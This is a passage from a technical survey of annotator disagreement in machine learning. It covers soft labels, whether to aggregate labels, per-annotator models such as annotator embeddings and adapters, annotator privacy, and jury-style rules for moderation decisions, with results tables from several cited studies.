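| Official labels | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Average shares for the category | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Shares for each image | 0.49 | 0.35 |
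| One label drawn at random from the shares at each pass | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Most of VGG's improvement came from knowing which categories people confuse, and PyramidNet did better with shares averaged over each category than with each image's own shares. Each image's own shares were clearly better for predicting how people would label images the network had not seen. Drawing labels at random in proportion to the shares worked about as well as using the shares directly, as expected, since the average loss is the same.

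Each CIFAR-10H image shows one thing, and annotators disagree because they cannot see it clearly, so the dataset is not evidence about differences of view. Peterson and colleagues also found that about 30% of the images accounted for most of the uncertainty. A project could therefore collect a few labels for every item and many more only for those that look doubtful.

### A hundred labels for each item

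Models trained on single answers may not learn how people's answers are split. To test this, Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items for a dataset called ChaosNLI (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020). Two-thirds of the items came from two entailment collections, SNLI and MNLI, and were chosen because only three of the five original annotators had picked the same label. For the rest, annotators judged which of two events better explained how a story reached its ending.

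The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For example, three of the original five annotators chose "entailment" for the claim that a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neutral", since she might not be. A soft label from the original five would have given "entailment" a share of 60%, but only 7% of the larger panel chose it. On other items, the annotators really did disagree. When a person glides under a huge parachute, 50 of the new annotators accepted that the person is "falling to safety" and 50 chose "neutral".

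The researchers then compared the shares with the probabilities from language models of the time, trained on more than 900,000 pairs with one label each. They used a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The shares from a second panel of 100 different people were within about 0.06 of the first panel's on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. The best model's distance was 0.22 on SNLI. On MNLI, no model did better than giving each of the three answers a probability of one-third, which had a distance of 0.30.

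The second panel's results show that the shares are reproducible, at least among screened crowd workers. Models trained on single labels did not learn those shares, even when they predicted the majority answer well. Their accuracy was about 90% on the items with the most agreement and about 50% on those with the least. Nie and colleagues did not train on the new shares, so ChaosNLI does not show how much soft labels would have helped.

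### Combining shares with a single label

A project that has a trusted label for each item can train on both that label and the share of annotators behind each answer, known as a soft label. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) gave a neural network one output for the trusted label and one for the soft label, and added the two losses together. The outputs share layers, so learning the soft label also affects how the network predicts the trusted one. They tested this on tagging parts of speech and on stemming, here judging whether a proposed stem belongs to a word.

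The official labels might contain information that the crowd's labels lack, so the researchers repeated the experiment with majority labels in the main task. The table gives accuracy against the official labels, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the results for the best of the three loss functions the researchers tried for the soft labels.

| Task | Label in the main task | Without shares | With shares |
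|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, cross-validation | Official | 85.7% | 86.8% |
| Parts of speech, cross-validation | Majority | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| Parts of speech, separate test set | Official | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| Parts of speech, separate test set | Majority | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Stemming | Official | 73.6% | 77.1% |
| Stemming | Majority | 71.3% | 77.5% |

Adding shares helped in every row, but for part-of-speech tagging it helped much less than using better labels. In cross-validation, replacing majority labels with official ones raised scores by about ten points, while adding shares raised them by about one. In stemming, adding shares raised accuracy by more, but F1 fell slightly under all three loss functions when the main task used majority labels.

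Fornaciari and colleagues made the soft labels in this experiment by passing the annotators' labels through the softmax function instead of using the raw shares. Softmax keeps every answer's probability above zero, but it can change the shares considerably. A 3–2 vote becomes 73% and 27% if softmax is applied to the counts, or 55% and 45% if it is applied to the shares. A model trained on these targets learns the altered figures, so the raw shares are a better target if the model is meant to predict the share of annotators behind each answer.

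Uma and colleagues compared training methods on six datasets, covering four language tasks and two image collections. Training on soft labels alone worked best when each item had many labels from accurate annotators, and in those cases it even outperformed training on expert labels. CIFAR-10H is one such dataset, with 51 labels per image from people who matched the official label 95% of the time. LabelMe, the collection of street and landscape photographs, averaged only 2.5 labels per image and 69% accuracy. For datasets without many good labels, combining expert and soft labels generally gave the best accuracy against the experts' answers.

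Uma and colleagues deliberately left out subjective tasks. Their advice to use soft labels when annotators are accurate is hard to apply to offence or irony, where there is no expert answer to measure accuracy against.

### When a vote trains a better model

If each item has one correct answer, voting before training removes errors, but it also discards information. In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off. They defined the loss for separate labels as the average over an item's labels, so by the identity they compared training on shares with training on a combined label.

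They derived an upper limit on how much worse a trained classifier could be than the best possible one. The limit is lower for separate labels when

α / (1 − 1/√η) ≤ √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

Here α is how much combining the labels reduces the error rate, η is the extra information from having several labels per item, N is the number of items, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit does not hold. Separate labels are more likely to be the better choice when combining them would remove few errors. For a yes-or-no question, if annotators are wrong 40% of the time, a vote among three reduces the error rate only to 35%, and a vote among 25 reduces it to 15%. If annotators are wrong 20% of the time, a vote among three halves the error rate to 10%.

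Wei and colleagues concluded that projects should keep labels separate when annotators make many errors or when there are few labels per item, and combine them otherwise. The inequality only partly supports this, because it can also favour separate labels when annotators rarely make errors, since voting then removes few. It also compares worst cases, and real classifiers may behave differently.

Wei and colleagues' experiments with real annotators show more clearly when voting helps than when it hurts. On CIFAR-10N, which has three labels per image and an error rate of about 18%, accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy was 89.8% for separate labels and 89.5% for majority labels. They counted this as a win for separate labels, but across the three loss functions they tested, the difference had a p-value of 0.71 and could easily be chance. On CIFAR-10H, where fewer than 10% of labels were wrong,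 majority labels did significantly better. With 49 labels per image, accuracy was 81.7% for majority labels and 80.8% for separate ones.

This appears to contradict Peterson and colleagues, who found that shares improved accuracy on the same dataset. The choice of comparison label can't explain much of the difference, because Uma and colleagues found that CIFAR-10H's majority labels match its official ones 99% of the time. The two teams used different networks and training procedures, and both effects were about one percentage point. Projects can't count on shares to raise accuracy when a task has right answers and good annotators. Peterson and colleagues' results give stronger support for using shares to make a model less confident on doubtful items.

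### Results on subjective tasks

Recent work has moved to tasks where people differ in judgement. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, on datasets covering hate speech, abuse of chatbots, irony and the stance of news articles, with an average of three to five labels per item. They compared models trained on soft labels with models trained on majority labels, using a distance similar to the one for ChaosNLI.

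| Distance from annotators' shares (RoBERTa-large) | Majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Irony | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Stance | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The soft-label models' predictions were closer to the shares on all four tasks, as expected, since the models were trained to predict them. The gain was smallest on abuse, where annotators disagreed least. On irony, the soft-label model's average confidence was 89%, compared with 98% for the majority-label model. The lower confidence is appropriate because annotators disagreed about most of the irony posts.

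Muscato and colleagues also report that models trained on soft labels predicted the majority answer better on most tasks. They measured this with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories, giving rare ones equal weight. On hate speech, RoBERTa scored 72 with soft labels, while the models trained on hard labels scored below 50. But about 91.5% of the test posts were not hate speech, so a classifier that labelled every post that way would score 47.8. One of the comparison methods, an ensemble with a separate classifier for each annotator, scored exactly that. Much of the gap may therefore exist because the baselines had barely learned to detect hate speech, and better-tuned ones might narrow it. On abuse, RoBERTa predicted the majority answer better when trained on majority labels.

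To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also dropped items with no majority label. This removed the most evenly divided items, where soft labels differ most from any single answer.

According to Xu and Jurgens, several current models of disagreement combine two losses, one for the individual labels and one for the distance from the shares. If the model isn't told who annotated each item and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the cross-entropy minus a constant, the identity implies that both losses are lowest at the same prediction for each item. The second loss is then redundant, except that it changes how much each item counts.

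### Errors in the shares

Shares based on only three to five annotators contain the large sampling errors described earlier. These errors partly cancel out when the model learns from many similar comments, but a large network can memorise the share recorded for each comment, including its error. Sampling errors matter more in a test set, where each item's share serves as the correct answer.

Careless labels are a separate problem, and adding annotators does not solve it. If one label in ten is a coin flip, an answer with a true share of 0% will get about 5%, however many labels the project collects. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues therefore screened their annotators with control items on which more than 95% of an earlier panel had agreed. In the entailment tasks, 40% of applicants failed a five-question entry test. After the test, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers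 blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%.

A latent-truth model gives careless annotators less weight, but its probabilities measure how likely each answer is to be correct if only one can be, not how the annotators divided. For comment 2, 40% of annotators chose "toxic", while Dawid and Skene's model gave a probability of at most about 4% that the comment is toxic. A project has to decide which of these it wants to train its model to predict.

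### What a predicted share is good for

A predicted share is enough to pick out doubtful items for human review. A website could remove comments with a predicted share above 70%, leave up those below 30% and send the rest to a moderator. If the predictions matched the example table, comments 2 and 3 would go to the moderator.

A model may predict that 40% of people would find a comment toxic because people are divided, or because the model cannot distinguish a comment that everybody finds toxic from one that nobody does. A moderator should look at the comment in either case. But before a project reports that 40% of people would object to something, it should check the model's predictions against items with many labels.

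Shares also suit decisions that depend only on how common a view is among the annotators, such as removing any comment that more than a third of them would find toxic. They are not enough when it matters who objects. A predicted share of 40% could mean that nearly everyone in one group objects and almost nobody else does, or that every group is split the same way. To tell these cases apart, the model has to be trained on data that records which annotator gave each label.

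## Predicting each annotator's label

A multi-annotator model takes a comment and an annotator's ID and predicts the label that annotator would give. It learns from the filled cells of the annotation table and can then estimate the empty ones. For comment 2, it could predict that annotators 4 and 5 would object and the others would not.

### How much annotators share

Training uses only the cells that someone has filled in. If annotator j gave item i the label yᵢⱼ, the loss is

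Σ −log p(yᵢⱼ | item i, annotator j)

summed over the observed pairs of item and annotator. Empty cells add nothing, so annotators do not all have to label the same items. Unlike in the previous section, the prediction can now depend on who is labelling. For comment 2, a model that predicts 10% for annotators 1 to 3 and 90% for annotators 4 and 5 has an average loss of 0.11, compared with 0.67 at best without that information.

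The simplest design is to train a separate model for each annotator on only that person's labels. Each model has to learn the whole task, including what the annotators agree on, so this design needs the most labels per person.

A shared encoder avoids much of that repetition. The encoder is the part of a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, the small models that most of these studies use. The encoder is trained on everyone's labels, and each annotator has a separate output layer that uses those numbers to predict that person's answer. For a yes-or-no question, each output layer has about 1,500 adjustable numbers, which have to be learned from that person's labels alone.

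Models with annotator embeddings share the output layer across annotators too. A single network receives the text and a short list of numbers representing the annotator, and training adjusts those numbers along with the rest of the network. Researchers have used this design on datasets that average only a few dozen labels per annotator.

### Separate outputs for hate speech and emotions

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested separate models and shared encoders on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators marked posts as hate speech or not, giving about three labels per post and an average of 4,807 per annotator. The shared encoder had two versions, one with a joint output layer that produces a score for every annotator and one with a separate output layer for each. Each multi-annotator model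 predicted the majority label by a vote among its 18 predicted labels.

| Model | F1 on the majority label | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 21 |
| Separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158 |
| Shared encoder, joint output layer | 56.9 | 60.7 | 23 |
| Shared encoder, separate output layers | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22 |

Separate models did worst at predicting the majority label and took seven times as long to train as the shared encoder. Some annotators had labelled far fewer posts than others, so their models were probably weak. Separate output layers did best. They scored 2.2 points more than the model trained on majority labels and took about two minutes longer to train.

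It is unclear how much of that gain comes from modelling individuals. As the paper describes them, the joint and separate output layers can produce the same predictions, because each annotator has their own weights in both. Their scores still differ by 2.6 points, so details of training can matter as much as the choice of method. The model trained on majority labels also flagged more posts. It found 69% of the hateful ones, compared with 60% for separate outputs, but its precision was 50% compared with 59%. A higher cut-off for flagging posts might have closed some of the gap.

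The researchers also used the variance of the 18 predicted labels to find divisive posts. The variance is 0 if all 18 agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. It matched the real disagreement among annotators better than the majority-trained model's confidence did, and it averaged 0.170 when the predicted majority label was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so a project that only wants to find divisive posts does not need to predict individual labels.

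The second dataset was GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts that 82 people labelled for emotions. The researchers ran the test twice, once with all the annotators and once with only the 53 who had given more than 1,000 labels. The table gives F1 on the majority label.

| Emotion | All 82: majority labels | All 82: separate outputs | 53 annotators: majority labels | 53 annotators: separate outputs |
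|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40.4 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| Disgust | 38.8 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Fear | 59.0 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Joy | 47.8 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Sadness | 49.2 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Surprise | 41.0 | 39.0 | 39.4 | 40.2 |
| Average | 46.0 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

With all 82 annotators, separate outputs did worse on four of the six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and six had fewer than 100. The emotions are also rare. Annotators marked fear in 1.6% of posts on average, and at that rate, someone who labels 100 posts has a 20% chance of never marking it. An output layer trained without positive examples learns to predict "no" for every post, and that prediction counts as much as any other output's in the vote.

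Among the 53 prolific annotators, separate outputs scored higher on four emotions and lower on two. The four gains were each under one point, with overlapping ranges across repeated runs, and the two losses were larger. On average the methods tied. Keeping only annotators with enough labels removed the disadvantage of separate outputs but gave them no clear advantage, and it excluded a third of the annotators.

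### Annotator embeddings

Crowdsourced datasets often have hundreds of annotators who each label a little. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, designed an embedding model called AART for them. It adds two lists of numbers,

g(x, a) = e(x) + f(a)

where e(x) is the encoder's representation of text x and f(a) is the embedding of annotator a. The sum goes to an output layer that everyone shares.

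If that layer is a single linear step, the embedding shifts an annotator's scores by the same amount for every text. Suppose the network gives comment 1 a score of 4, comments 2 and 3 a score of 0, and comment 4 a score of −4. A score of s means the label is "toxic" with probability 1 / (1 + e^−s). Adding 2 for annotators 4 and 5 raises that probability for comment 2 from 50% to 88%, while subtracting 2 for annotators 1 to 3 lowers it to 12%. With these two shifts, the model predicts all 20 labels in the example table correctly.

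A shift can make an annotator stricter or more lenient, but it leaves the comments ranked in the same order for everyone, so it cannot represent one person who minds insults more than swearing and another who minds the opposite. Separate output layers can represent that difference because each has its own weights for the text, but they take far more labels to estimate than a shift does.

AART's training loss has two extra terms:

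loss + λ Σ ‖f(aⱼ)‖ + α Σ L_C(j, j′)

The term with λ penalises large embeddings. Like the partial pooling described earlier, it keeps predictions for people with few labels close to the prediction for a typical annotator. The term with α pulls two people's embeddings together if they gave the same text the same label and pushes them apart if they gave it different labels. This term made little difference except on irony, where training was unstable without it.

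Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART against separate output layers on three datasets. For each model, they calculated F1 for each annotator and averaged the results, and also calculated a single F1 over all the labels.

| Dataset | Score | Majority labels | Separate outputs | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (819 annotators) | Average per annotator | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| | All labels together | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
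| Irony (74 annotators) | Average per annotator | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| | All labels together | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets (334 annotators) | Average per annotator | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| | All labels together | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

On all three datasets, the model with separate outputs scored higher than the majority-trained model on all labels combined, but lower for the average annotator. This is partly because prolific annotators dominate the combined score. On the offensive tweets, people gave 60 labels on average, but the number varied widely. With separate outputs, accuracy for the quarter of annotators who had labelled least differed from accuracy for the rest by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for AART and 3 for the majority-trained model.

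This does not explain the irony results, since nearly every irony annotator labelled about 190 posts. A model can also raise the combined score by learning which annotators often answer "ironic", even if it predicts poorly which posts a given person finds ironic.

Modelling annotators individually did help those who often disagreed with the majority. On the toxic tweets, the majority-trained model was 20 points less accurate for the quarter of annotators who matched the majority least than for everyone else. This gap was 4 points with separate outputs and 5 with AART. On irony, both methods reduced the gap only from 14 points to 12.

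In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested embeddings with up to 1,481 annotators. Their model adds the embedding before the encoder processes the text and weights it according to the text, so the embedding can change which comments the model predicts a person will object to, as well as how many. They compared it with a model trained on the same separate labels without information about who gave them, which amounts to training on the share of annotators who gave each label. The table gives accuracy on individual labels for BERT-base. For the last two columns, the researchers trained on 70% of the annotators and tested on the other 30%.

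| Task | Annotators | Average labels each | Known annotators: text only | Known: with embedding | New annotators: text only | New: with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 41 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |
| Humour | 1,059 | 133 | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 819 | 60 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Entailment | 496 | 24 | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
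| Emotion | 82 | 2,361 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |

For known annotators, embeddings helped most on sentiment, even with only 41 labels per person. An alternative that averages over the labels a person has given before did better still on sentiment, with 62.9%. That average records little more than how often the person chose each of the five answers, so much of the difference between these annotators may lie in how they use the rating scale. On offensive tweets, knowing who was labelling added less than one point.

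### Annotators the model has not seen

Most of a product's users never labelled its training data. For such people, accuracy was lower with the embedding than without it on all five datasets, by about one point or less on four of them and by three points on sentiment (last two columns of the table). A new user has no trained embedding, and the network has learned to rely on one. A project that expects new users should keep a text-only model for them.

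A new annotator could also label a few items first. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a few labels on highly controversial texts were enough for a model to significantly outperform a general one.

Controversial texts are the most useful to ask a newcomer about. Suppose 40% of people are strict, like annotators 4 and 5, the rest are lenient, and everyone gives the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time. If a newcomer calls comment 2 toxic, the probability that they are strict rises from 40% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. Asking about comment 1 would not help, since strict and lenient people both call it toxic. Asking for age or gender takes even less of a newcomer's time, but it helps only if such traits predict labels, which the next section covers.

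While a project is still collecting labels, models can also help decide which annotators to ask. In *ACTOR* (2023), a model with separate outputs chooses both the next item and the annotator who should label it, to reduce the large amount of data such models need. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of choosing annotators on seven tasks. Choosing annotators reduced the number of labels needed, but success depended on having a large and diverse pool of them.

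### Generating an adapter for each annotator

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a network behaves while its original weights stay fixed. In the common low-rank form, a layer's weights W become W + BA, where A and B are narrow matrices with few numbers. Training a separate adapter for each annotator would allow richer differences than a shift in score, but the total size grows with the number of annotators. With RoBERTa-base, each adapter has about 660,000 numbers, so the 74 annotators in the irony dataset would need about 49 million.

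*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) trains a single small network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the adapters. The hypernetwork takes an embedding of the annotator and an embedding of the layer, and outputs A and B. For irony, it has 5.4 million trainable parameters.

The method's average F1 per annotator was higher than AART's on offensive tweets (70.2 versus 69.7) and toxic tweets (73.8 versus 71.1). On irony it scored 53.2, worse than both AART and the model trained on majority labels. It also ran about 16 times slower than an ordinary classifier.

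Its main advantage is that it trains 5.6 million parameters on the offensive tweets, while AART trains about 125 million. Nearly all of AART's parameters are in the shared encoder, since its 819 embeddings of 768 numbers each add up to only 0.6 million. The saving therefore comes from leaving the encoder unchanged and does not mean that the method needs fewer labels per person. If a project has already trained the encoder as a general classifier, the project can still use the unchanged encoder for people who have no adapter.

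### Grouping annotators by agreement

Sparse labels are less of a problem if annotators who label alike share an output layer. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculated kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both had labelled, and used it to sort annotators into groups. They then took a majority vote within each group and trained a model to predict each group's label. In the four-comment example, kappa is 1 between any two of annotators 1 to 3, 1 between annotators 4 and 5, and 0.2 between anyone in the first set and anyone in the second, so the two sets would form separate groups. Unlike NUTMEG, the method does not require information about annotators' backgrounds.

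The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In most of them, the same few people labelled every item, so there was no need to group annotators. The researchers could compare grouped and individual modelling on 15 datasets, using three groups in all but one. With the best of three model designs for each approach, grouped modelling did better on 13 of the 15. When both used separate output layers, it did better on 11, with an average macro-F1 of 64 against 57 for individual modelling.

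Three sentiment datasets account for more than four-fifths of that rise. Without them, the average rise is 1.5 points. On Nigerian Pidgin, separate outputs for individuals scored 25, and separate outputs for groups scored 63. Of the Pidgin posts, 55% are negative, and a classifier that always answered "negative" would score about 24, so the individual model had hardly learned the task. Some of the models trained on majority votes had hardly learned it either. The one for Mozambican Portuguese scored 26.5, which is what a classifier would get by always answering "neutral".

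Grouping annotators also does not guarantee that each group has a similar number of labels. In the Pidgin data, one annotator gave 7,982 labels and another gave 676. The three resulting groups had 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 training examples, so the smallest still covered only about a ninth of the posts.

Belay and colleagues scored every model on the overall majority label, so their results show that grouping can help predict that label but don't show whether it represents minority views better. Annotators can also be outvoted within their own group, and with only three groups, someone with an unusual view may be placed with people who don't share it.

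### When the task is hard

*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where people's values matter much less than they do for toxicity. Annotators read two neighbouring sentences and picked the connecting word that fitted best, such as "because" for a reason. Each item had about ten labels, and the 164 annotators gave an average of 448 labels each. The researchers trained models to predict either five broad relations or 17 narrow ones. Distance here means how far the predictions were from the actual shares of annotators who chose each relation, with 0 for a perfect match.

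| Model | Accuracy on individual labels, 5 relations | Same, 17 relations | Distance from shares, 5 relations | Same, 17 relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 44% | 28% | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Trained on shares | 46% | 29% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Separate outputs | 34% | 10% | not reported | not reported |
| Annotator embeddings | 84% | 44% | 0.12 | 0.45 |

With five relations, embeddings predicted individuals' labels far better than any other model and matched the shares about as well as the model trained on the shares. With 17, they were still the best at predicting individuals' labels, but their combined predictions were much further from the shares. A project that only needs to know how people would divide over many categories should train on shares. Separate outputs failed at both levels. With 17 relations, each annotator's output layer has to learn about 13,000 numbers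 from a few hundred labels.

To see why people disagreed, the researchers examined 100 items that the same three annotators had labelled. Of the 300 labels, 35% matched at least one other person's. Another 31% differed because the text allowed several readings, 15% because the sentences were complicated or someone had missed a cue, 11% because of errors and 8% because of the task's design. Yung and colleagues attribute the poor results with 17 relations to annotators behaving inconsistently on demanding items, although by this count ambiguity caused about twice as many differences as complicated sentences and missed cues.

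Individual annotators provide better evidence of inconsistency. One favoured contrast relations and another favoured causal ones, and the embedding model learned both preferences. Two others often chose "no relation", but the model failed to predict when. The researchers read those items and found that both annotators tended to choose it when unsure. Their labels depended on what each found difficult, which was harder for the model to learn than a steady preference.

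### Carelessness that looks like a view

A model that predicts each annotator's labels learns any regular pattern in them, whatever the cause. An embedding model could almost perfectly predict the labels of the Phrase Detectives player who called nearly every phrase a new entity, and would reproduce spam as if it were a perspective. It would learn a consistent misreading of the guidelines just as easily. High accuracy on an annotator's labels therefore doesn't show that they reflect a considered view.

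Random carelessness has the opposite effect, because no model can predict labels chosen at random. Ordinary inconsistency also limits accuracy. If people contradict themselves on a quarter of repeated yes-or-no items, the formula given earlier implies that they depart from their usual answer 15% of the time. Even a perfect model of everyone's usual answers would then match only 85% of the labels.

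The annotators whom the model predicts badly are often the dissenters, so removing them would remove dissenting labels. In the discourse study, accuracy with 17 relations was 25% for the annotators who agreed least with the majority and about 45% for the others. It was almost the same for annotators who gave many labels as for those who gave fewer. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found a similar pattern across a large collection of datasets with ordered ratings. Several kinds of model did better on annotators who tend to agree with others, while the number of labels an annotator gave had no significant positive correlation with performance.

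Part of this is unavoidable, since other people's labels help predict a typical annotator more than an unusual one. Some of the people who agree least with others may also be careless. Mokhberian and colleagues found that AART's embeddings arrange annotators largely by how often they match the majority, so people who click at random end up near people who disagree on principle. They acknowledge that their model cannot tell the two apart. They also warn that a coordinated group with bad intentions could gain more influence over such a model than over one shaped mainly by prolific annotators.

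Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest keeping only the best-performing outputs when some annotators have too few labels, but they also warn that selecting or weighting outputs to predict the majority label better could marginalise minority views even more than voting does. The checks described earlier, such as control items and repeated questions, are a safer basis for removing an annotator, and they work best before training.

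### Identifying individuals

Releasing a multi-annotator model exposes annotators more than releasing their labels does, because anyone with the model can predict how annotator 4 would judge a new statement about religion or race. Someone who identifies annotator 4 could then attribute opinions to a real person who never expressed them, and some of those predictions will be wrong. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues therefore advise considering the number of annotators before using the method, particularly for sensitive tasks such as detecting hate speech.

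Even if demographic data is left out of training, a model's record of how someone labels may give clues to who they are. When Deng and colleagues grouped the sentiment annotators by their past labels alone, the most common demographic traits differed from group to group. A project can reduce this risk by keeping the IDs and embeddings private and releasing only combined predictions, such as the share of annotators expected to object. With very few annotators, even a combined prediction can reveal how one of them would label an item.

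## Deciding whose judgement the model should follow

A multi-annotator model may predict that 35 out of 100 annotators would call a comment toxic, but a website still has to remove the comment or leave it up. The website's operator needs a rule for turning the predicted labels into one decision, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions.

### Rules for reaching one decision

Suppose that one group makes up 10% of the annotators. A model predicts that 80% of this group and 30% of everyone else would call a comment toxic. If every annotator counts equally, the share is

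0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35

If the group and everyone else each get half the weight, it is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

The table applies five rules to the same predictions. The mean rating assumes a scale from 0 to 4, where people who find the comment toxic rate it 3 and the others rate it 0.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all annotators | 35% | Leave up |
| Mean rating, removing comments at 1 or above | 1.05 | Remove |
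| Equal weight for the group and everyone else | 55% | Remove |
| Defer to the people targeted | 80% if the comment targets the group, 30% if it targets everyone else | Remove or leave up |
| Refer to a human if the two shares differ by more than 30 points | 50 points | Refer |

A majority vote counts how many people object, while the mean also reflects how strongly. Under equal weighting, each member of the group has nine times the weight of anyone outside it. The group needs more than 40% of the total weight to get this comment removed.

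Referring a comment to a moderator only postpones the choice, because the moderator also has to decide whose view to prefer. If there is no policy on this, each moderator will apply their own.

### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let practitioners set the weights openly by allocating seats on an imaginary jury. The system works in four steps:

1. A multi-annotator model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment. It combines the text with an embedding of the annotator and embeddings of the groups that the annotator belongs to.
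2. The practitioner chooses the make-up of a panel, such as six women and six men. A seat can also specify several traits at once.
3. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit, then averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw many times (100 in the published tests) and reports the median of the panels' averages.

A single panel would be a poor guide in close cases. Suppose panels of twelve voted on the comment in the example, with six seats for the group and six for everyone else. Just over half of the panels would have a majority for "toxic", a quarter would tie, and the rest would find the comment harmless. The median panel would cast seven votes for "toxic". The median of only 100 panels would still be a tie about a quarter of the time, but drawing more panels takes little computation because the model has already made its predictions. The system also shows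 how often panels of the same make-up reached a different verdict.

It can also search for the smallest change to a panel that would reverse the decision. If the group had one seat out of twelve, the expected number of votes for "toxic" would be 0.8 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.1. The group would need five seats to bring that number above six, so the smallest change would be to give it four more seats.

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on the social media comments that Kumar and colleagues collected. They tested it on 5,000 comments it had not seen and measured mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

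| Model | All annotators | Black annotators | White annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on combined ratings | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| Jury learning | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A version given annotators' groups but not their IDs had an error of 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the IDs. The full model was also better at predicting the average rating of the ten particular people who had rated a comment, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41, but it had the advantage of being given their IDs.

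The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design panels for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the panels. Compared with the original annotators, the panels had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White people and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary people. For the annotators the system drew for these panels, jury learning had an error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the model trained on combined ratings.

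On average, the moderators' panels changed 13.6% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Most of the changed decisions were about divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time on those comments and 37% on the others.

The 13.6% figure may overstate the effect of choosing a different panel, because Gordon and colleagues compared jury learning with a separately trained classifier. Some decisions may have changed because the two models predict differently. They could have isolated the panel's effect by using jury learning on both sides, with one panel that matched the original annotators. The figure also doesn't measure whether the changed decisions were better.

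### Deferring to the people a comment targets

The appropriate panel may depend on the comment. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a rule that reserves six of the twelve seats for women if a tweet contains #MeToo, and for Black annotators if it contains #BLM.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) estimate how members of the groups a comment targets would rate it. They argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms that group, because they bear the consequences and probably have the most relevant experience. One part of their system identifies the groups a comment targets. Another predicts a person's rating from the comment, the person's demographics and their answers to a short survey about life online.

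On Kumar and colleagues' data, the system predicted the average rating of the targeted group's members with an error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model without information about annotators. For comments that the group found at least somewhat offensive, the errors were 0.80 and 0.96, respectively.

The system was less reliable at identifying which groups a comment targeted. On 100 comments that the researchers themselves labelled, its list of targeted groups was exactly right 58% of the time and at least partly right 81% of the time. The test, as the paper describes it, scores the predictions for members of whichever group the system named, so naming the wrong group does not itself count as an error. A website using the system would face both wrongly named groups and wrong predictions.

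Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the predictions to flag comments on which the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, and sending those to human moderators. This is safer than automatically deferring to the targeted group, because being targeted does not always give people a special claim to decide. The targets in their data included people described as racist, and few would want racists to decide whether criticism of racism stays up. Deferring to the target also does not settle the matter when a comment sets two groups against each other.

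### Group averages and individual people

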